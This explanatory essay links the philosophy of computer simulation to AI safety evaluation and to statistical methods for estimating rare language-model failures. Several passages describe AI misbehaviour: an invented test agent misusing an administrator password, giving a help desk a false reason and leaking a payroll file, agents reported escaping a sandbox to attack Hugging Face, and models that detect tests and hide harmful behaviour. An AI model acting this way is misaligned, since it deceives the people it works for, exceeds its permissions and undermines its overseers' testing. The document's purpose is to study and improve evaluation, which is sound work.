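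### What a random simulation adds to its assumptions

A Monte Carlo simulation uses random numbers to carry out a calculation. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, give an example that averages $\sqrt{1-x^2}$ over many random numbers $x$ between 0 and 1. The average approaches $\pi/4$, about 0.7854. In one series, they got 0.8163 from 100 random numbers, 0.7959 from 1,000 and 0.7851 from 10,000.

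Beisbart and Norton argue that a computer simulation is an inference, which means that it only draws out what its assumptions already imply. It looks like an experiment because nobody knows the result until the computer has finished. They recognise two ways of learning about the world, discovery and inference. Discovery requires contact with the thing studied, as when the physicist Robert Millikan suspended charged oil drops in an electric field to find the charge of the electron. Inference transforms existing knowledge without new contact. A computer simulation of pollen drifting in a liquid involves no contact with pollen, so it cannot be discovery.

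Some simulations take their random numbers from a physical device, such as a Geiger counter, but the scientists who run them learn nothing about the device. They could replace it with a roulette wheel or a few lines of code and get practically the same result, because they only need numbers with a distribution they chose in advance.

Beisbart and Norton then write out the pollen simulation as an argument:

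1. The particle starts at position 0.
2. At each of 1,000 time steps, it moves by a random amount drawn from a stated distribution.
3. Its final position is therefore the sum of the 1,000 moves.
4. The average final position of many such particles is very probably close to the average that the rule in step 2 implies.

A simulation's result depends entirely on its starting point and its rule. If a real liquid has a current that the rule leaves out, simulating a billion particles will give a very precise answer about a liquid with no current.

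An inference can still tell people something they did not know. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two groups on a chessboard and gave every member a preference for neighbours from its own group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) recounts that the board ended up fully segregated even when this preference was mild. The rules imply this result, though hardly anyone would have guessed it. The chessboard cannot show whether real neighbourhoods segregate for the same reason.

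### The case for calling simulations experiments

One traditional distinction between experiments and simulations is that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest, while someone running a simulation controls only a model of it. Critics reply that this makes experiments look more direct than they are. Researchers who give a drug to mice usually want to know about people, so they too have to argue that what they learned from the mice holds for people.

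The philosopher Wendy Parker concludes that the value of a result as evidence depends on whether the system studied resembles the target in the relevant respects. Experiments are not automatically better evidence than simulations. For example, a simulation of the solar system based on good celestial mechanics represents the planets' orbits better than any laboratory experiment could.

Parker also asks for a demanding test, an idea she takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A simulation result supports a hypothesis if it would probably have been different had the hypothesis been false. Parker thinks too many modellers just set their output beside some observations and point out the similarity.

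Eric Winsberg, another philosopher, emphasises that simulations depend on much more than theory. Modellers also use approximations, computing tricks, long calibration and even deliberate fictions. "Artificial viscosity", for example, treats a fluid as much thicker than it is so that the calculation works. Winsberg thinks that such techniques earn trust as laboratory instruments do, by working over a long period. He also warns that simulation results are "not automatically reliable".

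*Why computer simulations are not inferences* replies directly to Beisbart and Norton. It grants that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but denies that people use or learn from simulations the way they use or learn from arguments. It instead calls simulations "surrogate experiments", which people knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of thing.

These positions are closer than they seem. Beisbart and Norton can agree that a computed orbit gives us good reason to believe something about a planet, because the equations of motion rest on centuries of observation, and that support extends to the simulation's result. Parker is right that similarity is what matters, but running a simulation can't establish its similarity to the target. Researchers have to learn about the target by other means, either before building the simulation or when checking it afterwards.

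### Is any of this new?

Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, say that simulations raise "few if any new philosophical problems". Scientists who use simulations draw conclusions about a stand-in and then apply them to the target, as people did with wind tunnels and clinical trials long before they had computers. On this view, a simulation raises two separate questions. One is whether the computer solved the equations accurately enough, which is a mathematical question. The other is whether the equations describe the target, which scientists have to ask about any model.

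Winsberg answers that modellers often cannot separate the two questions. They sometimes choose equations partly because the errors in them will cancel errors in the calculation, and then test the equations and calculation together against known facts. Frigg and Reiss still think the questions are worth keeping apart, but they concede that simulation brings a new difficulty to modelling. If a model that can be solved exactly fails to fit the data, its assumptions must be wrong, but if a simulation fails, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the calculation or both. Even when a simulation succeeds, two errors may be cancelling each other, in which case nobody should rely on it under new conditions.

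AI evaluators have the same problem. If an agent fails a task, the cause may be the model, the harness or the grader. Success can mislead them too. Suppose a simulated network is easier to attack than a real one, but the harness gives the model worse tools than a real attacker would have. These two errors might happen to cancel, leaving the measured success rate about right, but improving the tools would then make it badly wrong.

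Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, thinks Frigg and Reiss have missed the main novelty, which is that computers push people out of the centre of science. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified, and essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from knowing them. Most simulations are essentially opaque to everyone because they run too many steps too quickly for anyone to follow.

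Beisbart and Norton reply that an argument can be sound even if no human can follow it, much as Teller said of proofs that nobody can survey. Julian Newman's reply is more practical. He blames opacity on poor software engineering and says that a well-designed program isn't opaque. Durán and Formanek (2018) disagree in *Grounds for Trust*. They say good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the inner workings of each component so that others can use it without knowing them.

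Opacity is a worse problem for some computed results than for others. The only reason to believe the pollen simulation is that the computer followed the rules, so it matters a lot that nobody can retrace the steps. An AI model is just as opaque, but evaluators can see what it did, as a biologist can see that a mouse pressed a lever without tracing the signals in its brain. Opacity becomes a problem when evaluators want to predict what the model will do somewhere else, because they can't follow the process behind the behaviour and so don't know which features of the test it depended on.

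### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

If no one can check a simulation's steps, it is not obvious why anyone should believe its result. Durán and Formanek answer with computational reliabilism, which they adapt from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. He held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. People can rely on their eyesight, for example, without being able to explain how it works.

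Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability for computer simulations: verification and validation, robustness analysis (roughly, checking whether the result holds when the model is changed), a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. None of these requires anyone to follow the whole computation.

The main objection comes from Humphreys, and *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) takes it seriously. A face-recognition program might identify the right suspect almost every time and then name an innocent person. One error barely changes its success rate, but Humphreys argues that a sufficiently bad error can be a reason to stop calling the program reliable, however rare such errors are.

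Durán's real example is the Ariane 5 rocket. Its navigation software had worked on the earlier Ariane 4 and in all the testing for Ariane 5. The rocket broke up and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because the software failed to convert a 64-bit number for its horizontal velocity to 16 bits. Engineers had reused the code without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path.

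Durán attributes errors like this to an indicator of reliability that is inadequate, incorrect or missing. A reliabilist can therefore say that the engineers' trust in the software was never fully justified. This diagnosis is reasonable after the crash, but it would have helped before the launch only if somebody had known which check was missing.

The objection is especially strong in AI safety because the failures that worry people most are rare and serious. As with Ariane 5, much of the confidence in any new model's tests comes from how well those tests worked on earlier, weaker models.

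John Symons and Jack Horner also object that errors aren't spread at random through a program, so a sample of its behaviour may provide little evidence about the rest. The encyclopedia entry adds that each source of reliability must itself be shown to be reliable, and that Durán and Formanek don't say where this chain ends.

### True models and adequate ones

In 1994, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* that nobody can show a computer model of a natural system to be true. Logic and mathematics deal with closed systems, in which the assumptions determine the answer. Groundwater is an open system, and a model of its flow needs values that nobody has measured, such as those for the rock between boreholes and for future rainfall.

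These gaps weaken both failed and successful predictions as evidence. If a prediction fails, the modellers can blame an input and keep the theory. If it succeeds, two mistakes may have cancelled out, or a quite different model may fit the same measurements equally well. Agreement with the data gives a model some support, but never settles that it is true. Oreskes and her colleagues also disliked calling models "validated". Validity is a property of logical arguments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts their point, and the word may make people overconfident. (Validation in the modest sense, comparing a simulation with the real thing, survives this criticism.)

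Parker, writing about climate models, argues that a model has to be adequate for a purpose but doesn't have to be true. A climate model might predict the change in average global temperature to within half a degree and still be useless for predicting rainfall in one valley. Scientists can therefore test whether a model is good enough for a particular purpose without asking whether it is correct in general. The purpose also determines how good the model has to be, since a detailed numerical prediction needs a better model than a broad claim about how a type of system behaves.

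This only partly solves the problem. A climate model that matches the past century's temperatures may not be adequate for an atmosphere with twice as much carbon dioxide, and nobody can yet check it against such an atmosphere. Anyone who uses the model for that purpose still has to argue that the past is a good guide to those conditions.

For AI evaluations, Parker's approach is clearly better than asking whether a test is "realistic". A simulated network with no defenders may be adequate for showing that a model can plan and carry out a long series of steps, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often the model would succeed against companies that employ security staff.

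### The real model in imitated surroundings

Beisbart and Norton's point about the Geiger counter is a useful test for AI evaluations. A simulation is not an experiment on its source of random numbers, because replacing that source with another makes no real difference to the simulation. But replacing the tested AI model may change the results a great deal, and evaluators run the test to find out how. The run is an experiment on the model, because evaluators are interacting directly with the model they want to learn about and recording something about it that they did not know.

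The tested model's surroundings, by contrast, include network rules and simulated users' instructions that the testers wrote, so whatever these contribute to the result is an assumption or follows from one. A language model that plays a customer is also a real model, but it belongs with the surroundings because nobody runs the test to learn about it.

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether an agent will exceed its permissions during office work. Testers simulate a small firm's network and leave an administrator's password in a shared folder. Another language model plays the help desk, and an alarm goes off after five failed logins. The agent is told to recover a missing payroll report and to stay within its own account. After 50 runs, the testers report four findings.

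| Reported finding | What the testers observed | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used the administrator's password in 9 of 50 runs | The agent opened the file and entered the password | Real offices leave passwords where an agent will find them |
| The help desk gave the agent extra access in 6 runs | The agent asked for access and gave a false reason | A human at the help desk would have agreed |
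| The agent never set off the alarm | The agent never failed to log in more than twice | A real firm's alarm would follow the same rule |
| The resulting leak would have cost the firm $2 million | The agent sent the payroll file to an outside address | Everything that happens after the file leaves |

The 9 in 50 is a real measurement of the agent, but only for this task in this network. To estimate how often the agent would misuse a password in ordinary work, the developer also needs to know how often it would encounter one there. If that happens in 3% of tasks, the estimate is $0.18 \times 0.03 = 0.0054$, or 54 misuses in 10,000 tasks. If it happens in 0.3% of tasks, the estimate is about 5. Another 50,000 runs would make the 0.18 very precise but would not reduce this tenfold uncertainty. To reduce it, someone has to measure how often passwords come up in real offices.

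As a run goes on, it also becomes harder to separate what the testers observe from what they assume. Once the simulated help desk has agreed to a request, everything the agent does next is a real response to a situation that a human might never have allowed.

Testers can replace some assumptions with observations by using real parts in a simulation. If the imitated file server runs the same software that companies use, a successful break-in also shows that the agent can break into a server running that software. A break-in doesn't show this if a language model makes up the server's replies, as in OpenAI's tests of coding agents. When OpenAI's agents left their sandbox in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, the servers were real, so nobody had to assume how they would respond.

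An unrealistic simulated environment can also distort the observations. Unlike a wing in a wind tunnel, a language model may detect that a network is simulated and behave differently than it would in a real one.

The philosopher Mary Morgan suggested that simulations cannot surprise people in the way experiments can. Emily Parke replied that modellers are surprised all the time, because they can't foresee everything their rules imply and often did not write all the code. Adrian Curry defended a version of Morgan's idea, in which the special surprise of an experiment comes from bringing theory into contact with the world. An AI evaluation can produce both kinds of surprise. Testers learn about their own design if they find that two harmless-looking permissions in their imitated network add up to full access, and they learn about the agent if it invents a false reason to give the help desk.

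### When people bring different theories to the same result

Some sceptics think that evaluations do little to resolve disagreements about how AI systems work. Two deliberately unrealistic models illustrate the argument. One is a table that contains a good answer to every question in the test and nothing else. It scores well on a test of dangerous knowledge but couldn't help anyone with a new question. The other recognises every question in the test and sends it to a harmless component, but uses its full abilities for everything else. It appears incapable but is dangerous. A record of the test's questions and answers couldn't distinguish either one from an ordinary model that gave the same answers. Anyone who rules them out relies on a theory of what models are like inside, and people have different theories.

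A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose that two evaluators each think there is a 50% chance that an agent would abuse its access in real work. The agent then goes through a test without abusing anything. Both evaluators expected a harmless agent to pass with probability 0.99. The first thinks that a harmful agent would usually give itself away and would pass with probability only 0.2. The second thinks that a harmful agent would probably recognise the test and would pass with probability 0.97. By Bayes' rule, the first should now put the chance of abuse at

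$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.99} \approx 17\%,$$

while the second should put it at

$$\frac{0.97}{0.97 + 0.99} \approx 49\%.$$

Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and if the agent recognises the test every time, repeating it would do little to resolve their disagreement.

As the sceptics say, a test result has no meaning without some theory, but this is true in every science. Oreskes and her colleagues made much the same point about groundwater models, and geologists still change one another's minds. Evaluators can also rule out a model that only looks up stored answers by writing new questions. A model that detects when it is being tested is harder to rule out, since language models already recognise many tests.

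A better reply is that people can test theories by scoring the forecasts made from them. Before a release, each evaluator can write down how often they expect the agent to abuse its access in real use. After the release, they can count the actual cases, as Williams and colleagues did with their predictions for GPT-5.4. If one evaluator forecast 2 cases in 100,000 tasks, the other forecast 200, and the count is 170, the second evaluator's theory has done far better, whatever either thought of the original test.

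Scoring works only where the theories predict different things that people can observe in time. One theory might be that an agent will behave well in every ordinary task and cause harm only when it gets an opportunity it has never had. Another might be that the agent is harmless. Both predict the same clean record, so a year of good behaviour would favour neither.

The two evaluators must then look for a forecast on which they differ. They could give the agent the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the agent abuses its access only in the second version, that strongly supports the theory that it hides its behaviour. If it behaves well in both, anyone who still holds that theory has to claim that the agent saw through the better disguise too, and should be able to say what disguise would fool it.

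## How much many runs can say about rare failures

If a million test conversations produce no failures, counting failures can't settle a disagreement, and the testers still have to work out how low a failure rate that result supports. Even very rare failures add up at the current scale of use. Liu, Didier and colleagues note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen about 250 times a day.

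### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ on each run and that the runs are independent. The probability that all $n$ runs pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find an upper limit for $p$, statisticians ask how high it would have to be for a clean record to have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. This is the rule of three: no failures in $n$ independent runs gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. (It doesn't follow that the rate is below $3/n$ with 95% probability, because that also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test.)

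A million runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 3 in a million. If the true rate is one in ten million, the testers should expect 0.1 failures in a million runs, and their chance of seeing at least one is $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or about 10%. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, they need about 30 million runs.

A test with a few failures can still be good evidence of a low failure rate. With one failure in $n$ runs the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and with two to about $6.3/n$. A million runs with one failure are still much better evidence of a low rate than 100,000 runs with none.

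### What weakens the bound

The rule assumes independent runs, but testers often sample many replies to the same prompt. Suppose they write 10,000 prompts and sample 100 replies to each, for a million runs. A prompt that makes the model fail once will probably make it fail again, so another reply to an old prompt adds less information than a reply to a new one.

The standard correction, which Kaur sets out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), divides the number of runs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Here $m$ is the number of runs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the effective sample size is

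$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1 + 99 \times 0.5} \approx 20{,}000.$$

The rule of three then gives a bound of about 1.5 in 10,000, fifty times weaker than 3 in a million. Sampling 1,000 replies to each prompt instead of 100 would take ten times as much computation and barely change the effective sample size. Using twice as many prompts with half as many replies to each would nearly double the effective sample size and require no more computation.

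Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide for clean records, because statisticians designed it for the variance of an average. A more careful method, the beta-binomial model, lets the failure rate vary between prompts. For the same example, it gives a bound of about 6 in 100,000. The rough correction was too pessimistic here, but the million runs still give only the bound that about 52,000 independent runs would.

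Published results often leave out what readers need for either calculation. One of Kaur's examples is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which describes the model and its tests. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts drew at least one reply that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The share of such prompts is therefore between about 0.3% and 3.1%. But users receive individual replies, and the card reports only the number of prompts, so readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

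Grading errors weaken the bound too. If a grader misses half of all failures, the testers see failures at a rate of $p/2$, so the bound on $p$ doubles. For a million independent runs, it rises from 3 in a million to 6 in a million. This assumes that the grader misses failures at random. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, such as a lie that it marks as true, the runs give no bound on the rate of that kind.

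False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, and the model fails once in a million runs. In a million runs, a reviewer would then have to find about one real failure among about 1,000 false alarms.

Even with perfect grading, the bound applies only to inputs like those in the test.

### Systems that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into these limits decades ago with aircraft software. The rule of three implies that showing a failure rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour, the usual threshold for aircraft, takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could establish such a rate for software by testing.

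They also criticised getting around this problem by multiplying the failure rates of separately written versions of a program, which assumes that the versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours, multiplying suggests that both fail together about once in a billion hours. But programmers often make mistakes in the same difficult places, and the only way to test the assumption directly is to measure how often both versions fail together, which again takes billions of hours. Multiplying the failure rates of an AI model and its monitor requires the same assumption.

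Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that before the test every failure rate seems equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $s$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, and only about a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. After a million clean conversations, the same formula gives a 1% chance that the next 99 million are also clean. People who are much more confident than this must have reasons beyond the test results, possibly good ones, such as knowledge of how engineers built the system.

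In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the rate on American roads, which was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and engineers would surely change the software in that time.

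Language models can be tested much faster than cars because a company can run thousands of copies at once. Ordinary testing can therefore measure failure rates around one in a million, at least for short conversations. For much lower rates, testers face the same problem as Butler and Finelli, which is that the required testing would take too long to be practical.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean result should change anyone's mind, which an upper bound doesn't show. Here the ratio is the probability of a clean result if the model is at elevated risk, divided by the probability of a clean result if the risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it strongly favours the acceptable-risk hypothesis.

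Suppose that a model with elevated risk gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one to one in 2,000. The test has 520 prompts, as many as AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

$$\left(\frac{1 - 0.001}{1 - 0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77.$$

Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of elevated risk at about 44%, only slightly down from 50%. The absence of failures is informative only where failures were likely to appear. If the rates were instead one in 100 and one in 200, the same clean result would have a ratio of about 0.07, and the chance of elevated risk would fall to 7%.

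Kaur's evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one result could shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. For evidence of safety from a set of prompts, testers reach this ceiling when they use the whole budget and every run is clean. The table shows how many independent clean runs testers need to reduce the odds of elevated risk by various factors. Each row compares the harm rate in the first column with half that rate.

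| Harm rate if risk is elevated | Runs to halve the odds | Runs to cut them tenfold | Runs to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The right column depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is dangerous start even, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold reduction in those odds.

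Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 independent runs are feasible. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, completing that many runs without seeing the harm cannot halve the odds. For harms rarer than this, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of making benchmarks larger.

The budget is an assumption, though, and doubling it halves the limit. OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations would lower the limit to about one in a million if they were all independent. "Infeasible" here means too expensive for now, and a company with more computing power can lower the limit.

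Kaur also argues that a clean record can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of one in 100, the clean record carries 1.4 times as much information. But a model with that harm rate would produce about five harmful replies in 520, so seeing only one is also evidence for the safer hypothesis, though weaker than seeing none.

### Why attack success is the wrong measure

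One attempt by expert attackers can provide far more evidence than one run from a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign would draw harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is $0.1/0.9$, so the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that a list of prompts with a harm rate of one in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean runs to provide the same evidence.

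Now suppose a second campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because the grader also counts alarming but useless answers. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of $0.10/0.15$, or about 0.67. Even five independent failures are weaker evidence than a single failure of the first campaign. Both campaigns have the same success rate against dangerous models, so readers also need the success rate against acceptable models to interpret a failed attack.

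To measure the success rate against dangerous models, testers need a model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because someone first has to establish that the models are acceptable. The percentages in these examples are Kaur's illustrations and don't come from real campaigns.

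These calculations assume that the trials are approximately independent. Prompts written from a shared template are not independent, and neither are questions that an expert chooses based on earlier replies. A hundred questions chosen this way form one campaign and count as one trial. To get a second trial, the testers have to start again, for example with a different expert who has not seen the first attempt.

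Evaluation awareness most severely limits what many runs can show about rare failures. If there is a 90% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well in every run, the likelihood ratio of a clean record under a dangerous versus a safe model can't fall below 0.9, however many runs the testers make.

Kaur writes that a method for eliciting failures would overturn the limit if the compute it needed grew more slowly than the failures' rarity. Statisticians have long had methods like this for rare events in physics and engineering, and several groups have adapted them to language models. In restricted settings, the adapted methods get past the limit because they use more information than a count of passes and failures.

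### Sampling from a worse model

Importance sampling tests a copy of the model altered to fail much more often, then corrects the results for the alteration.

Suppose that a model has two harmful replies to a certain request. It gives reply A with probability 2 in 100,000 and reply B with probability 8 in 100,000, so its total failure rate is one in 10,000. The altered copy gives A 10% of the time and B 40% of the time. Whenever the copy gives a harmful reply, the testers assign it a weight, which is the reply's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Here the weight is 0.0002 for both replies. If 50 of 100 replies from the copy are harmful, the estimate is

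$$\frac{50 \times 0.0002}{100} = 0.0001,$$

which is exactly right. A hundred replies from the original model would almost certainly have contained no failure at all.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the copy by steering. They run the model on harmful and harmless examples, record its activations (the numbers its internal units produce), and take the difference between the averages for the two sets. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests. They then bring the copy closer to the original, for instance by switching to the original after the first few tokens, and choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

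They tested this on five open models with 313 harmful requests and no jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). Their estimates broadly agreed with those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most probable reply to each request, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Small changes in wording also had large effects. When Angell and colleagues reworded a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Repeated samples of one prompt can therefore be a very poor guide to how a model responds to similar prompts.

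The method needs access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. It also relies on another model to classify replies as harmful. The tests covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. The smallest estimates, some below one in a billion, remain unchecked because the plain sampling used for comparison could not detect anything much rarer than one in 10,000.

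Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, checked estimates of much rarer events. They chose events whose probability they could also calculate accurately in another way, such as a given token appearing somewhere in a short text. They fine-tuned the copy instead of steering it. At each step, the copy wrote a batch of texts, and training then made the target token more likely while penalising the copy for straying from the original model. The penalty increased when the weights on the texts became too uneven. After 300 steps, they froze the copy and used fresh samples from it for the estimate.

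On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with about 120 million parameters, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, including the computation used to train the copy. For 50-token texts, it needed about 1,100 samples after training to get within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time, while plain sampling would have needed about 92 million.

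The advantage shrank quickly for more complicated events. When the text had to contain three given words in any order, the best gain was about 11-fold, and for the more common combinations the training took more compute than it saved. Yang and colleagues chose these events rather than safety failures because nobody has a reliable reference value for the probability of, say, an agent deleting a database.

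Importance sampling goes wrong when the altered copy fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the copy in the invented example gives reply A half the time and reply B only once in 100,000 replies. A hundred samples will probably contain about 50 A's and no B's. Each A has a weight of 0.00004, so the estimate is 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. Nothing in the sample looks wrong, because all the weights are equal. In the rare sample that includes a B, its weight of 8 raises the estimate to 8%. The estimates would average to the true rate over endless repetitions, but almost every individual estimate is badly off.

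Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm from the observed weights that the copy covers every way of failing. This is a serious weakness for safety, because an altered copy is most likely to miss the failures that testers didn't think of.

Long runs add another difficulty because a text's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio were off by 5% in the same direction, the error would be about 11-fold after 50 tokens and more than $10^{21}$-fold after 1,000. Yang and colleagues kept large gains up to 50 tokens, but an agent may write many thousands in one run.

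### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Another family of methods breaks a rare failure into stages. A failure with a probability of one in a million might be split into six stages, each with a one in ten chance of following from the one before. Testers can estimate each stage's probability from 1,000 samples, continuing only from those that got through the previous stage, and multiply the six results. In the ideal case this takes 6,000 samples and has a typical error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need roughly 18 million samples for the same accuracy.

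Liu and colleagues use a version called a weighted ensemble, which always samples from the original model:

1. Start many replies to the same prompt, with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. Let the model write a few more tokens of each.
3. Group the partial replies by a signal of how likely they are to end in failure.
4. Copy replies in thinly populated groups and drop some from crowded ones, sharing out the weights so that each group's total stays the same.
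5. Repeat until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

For example, if a promising group contains one reply with a weight of 0.01, the method might continue it in ten different ways, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is correct on average whatever signal the testers use for grouping, but a poor signal makes any single estimate less accurate, sometimes less accurate than one from plain sampling.

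The reported gains are small. In one experiment, a 33-million-parameter model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation, which had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. The best signal used the model's activations early on and a toxicity score later, and was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. The toxicity score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient, probably because it's hard to tell from the first words of a story how it will end.

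Even the best version's estimates varied between repetitions by more than their average value. The plain-sampling figure that Liu and colleagues used as the correct answer is also uncertain by nearly 30%, because it rests on about 13 toxic stories in a million. Differences of a few percentage points between the methods' average errors are therefore weak evidence that one method is more accurate than another.

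Weighted ensembles have one clear advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. In a test with another story, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the existing samples. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was then 58% away from the reference, because its altered copy had concentrated on failures under the old definition. Estimates from the weighted ensembles that used activations stayed within about 2% of the reference.

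Splitting can also work on activations alone, without generating any text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies a different kind of rarity, which is how often a random input makes a model pick one particular next token. The model always picks its most probable token, so the randomness comes from the input.

The method fits a probability distribution to the model's final-layer activations and draws a population from it. It scores each member by how close the target token is to being the model's first choice. It then discards the lowest scorers, copies the rest, changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current threshold, and repeats until the target token is the first choice. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survived each stage.

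This method's estimates generally centred closer to the truth than those of rival methods in tests on transformers of one to four layers, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It also produced some severe underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a mismatch between their fitted distribution and the extremes of the real activations. Drawing more samples from the same fitted distribution would not correct this error.

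Both kinds of splitting require measurable partial progress. An agent that works normally for hours and then deletes a database in a single step may give no useful sign beforehand, leaving testers no intermediate stage to sample from.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Deployment also brings new prompts, some worse than any in the test. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such extremes. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements.

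*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates a language model's failure probability on each of many prompts. Using the highest of these probabilities, it fits a curve to how quickly the number of prompts falls as the failure probability rises. It then extends the curve to the much larger number of prompts that the model will receive in use.

Suppose that out of 1,000 test prompts, 100 have a failure probability above one in a million, 10 have a probability above one in 100,000, and one has a probability above one in 10,000. Each time the failure threshold rises tenfold, a tenth as many prompts exceed it. If the pattern continues, about one prompt in 100,000 will make the model fail more than 1% of the time, although the testers never saw a prompt nearly as bad.

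Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones's team found that estimating each prompt's failure probability by sampling took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful reply instead. This ignores the many other harmful replies a model can usually give.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to supply the missing probabilities. They wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, made a forecast from 30% of the rewordings, and found that it closely matched the worst risks in the other 70%. But this was an easy test, because the split was random and most of the unseen prompts were rewordings of requests the forecast had already used. The unseen set was also only a little over twice as large as the set used for the forecast. A company that tests thousands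 of prompts and answers billions has to extrapolate much further.

The extrapolation assumes that the worst prompts in use will continue the pattern of the worst prompts in the test. It doesn't account for a jailbreak that works every time and looks nothing like any test prompt. Once such a jailbreak spreads online, it may make up a substantial share of the harmful requests.

### Calculating instead of sampling

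A programme associated with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, tries to estimate the probabilities of rare events from the structure of the network. Its researchers hope to learn how likely a failure is without having to produce one.

In the simplest case, a standard formula gives the probability of a rare failure without sampling any failures. Suppose a unit in a network triggers a failure when its value is more than five standard deviations above average. If its values follow a normal distribution, the probability is about 3 in ten million. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If the values instead follow a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has the same bell shape but more extreme values, the probability is about 7 in 10,000, over 2,000 times higher. Data from ordinary inputs might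 not be enough to tell the two distributions apart.

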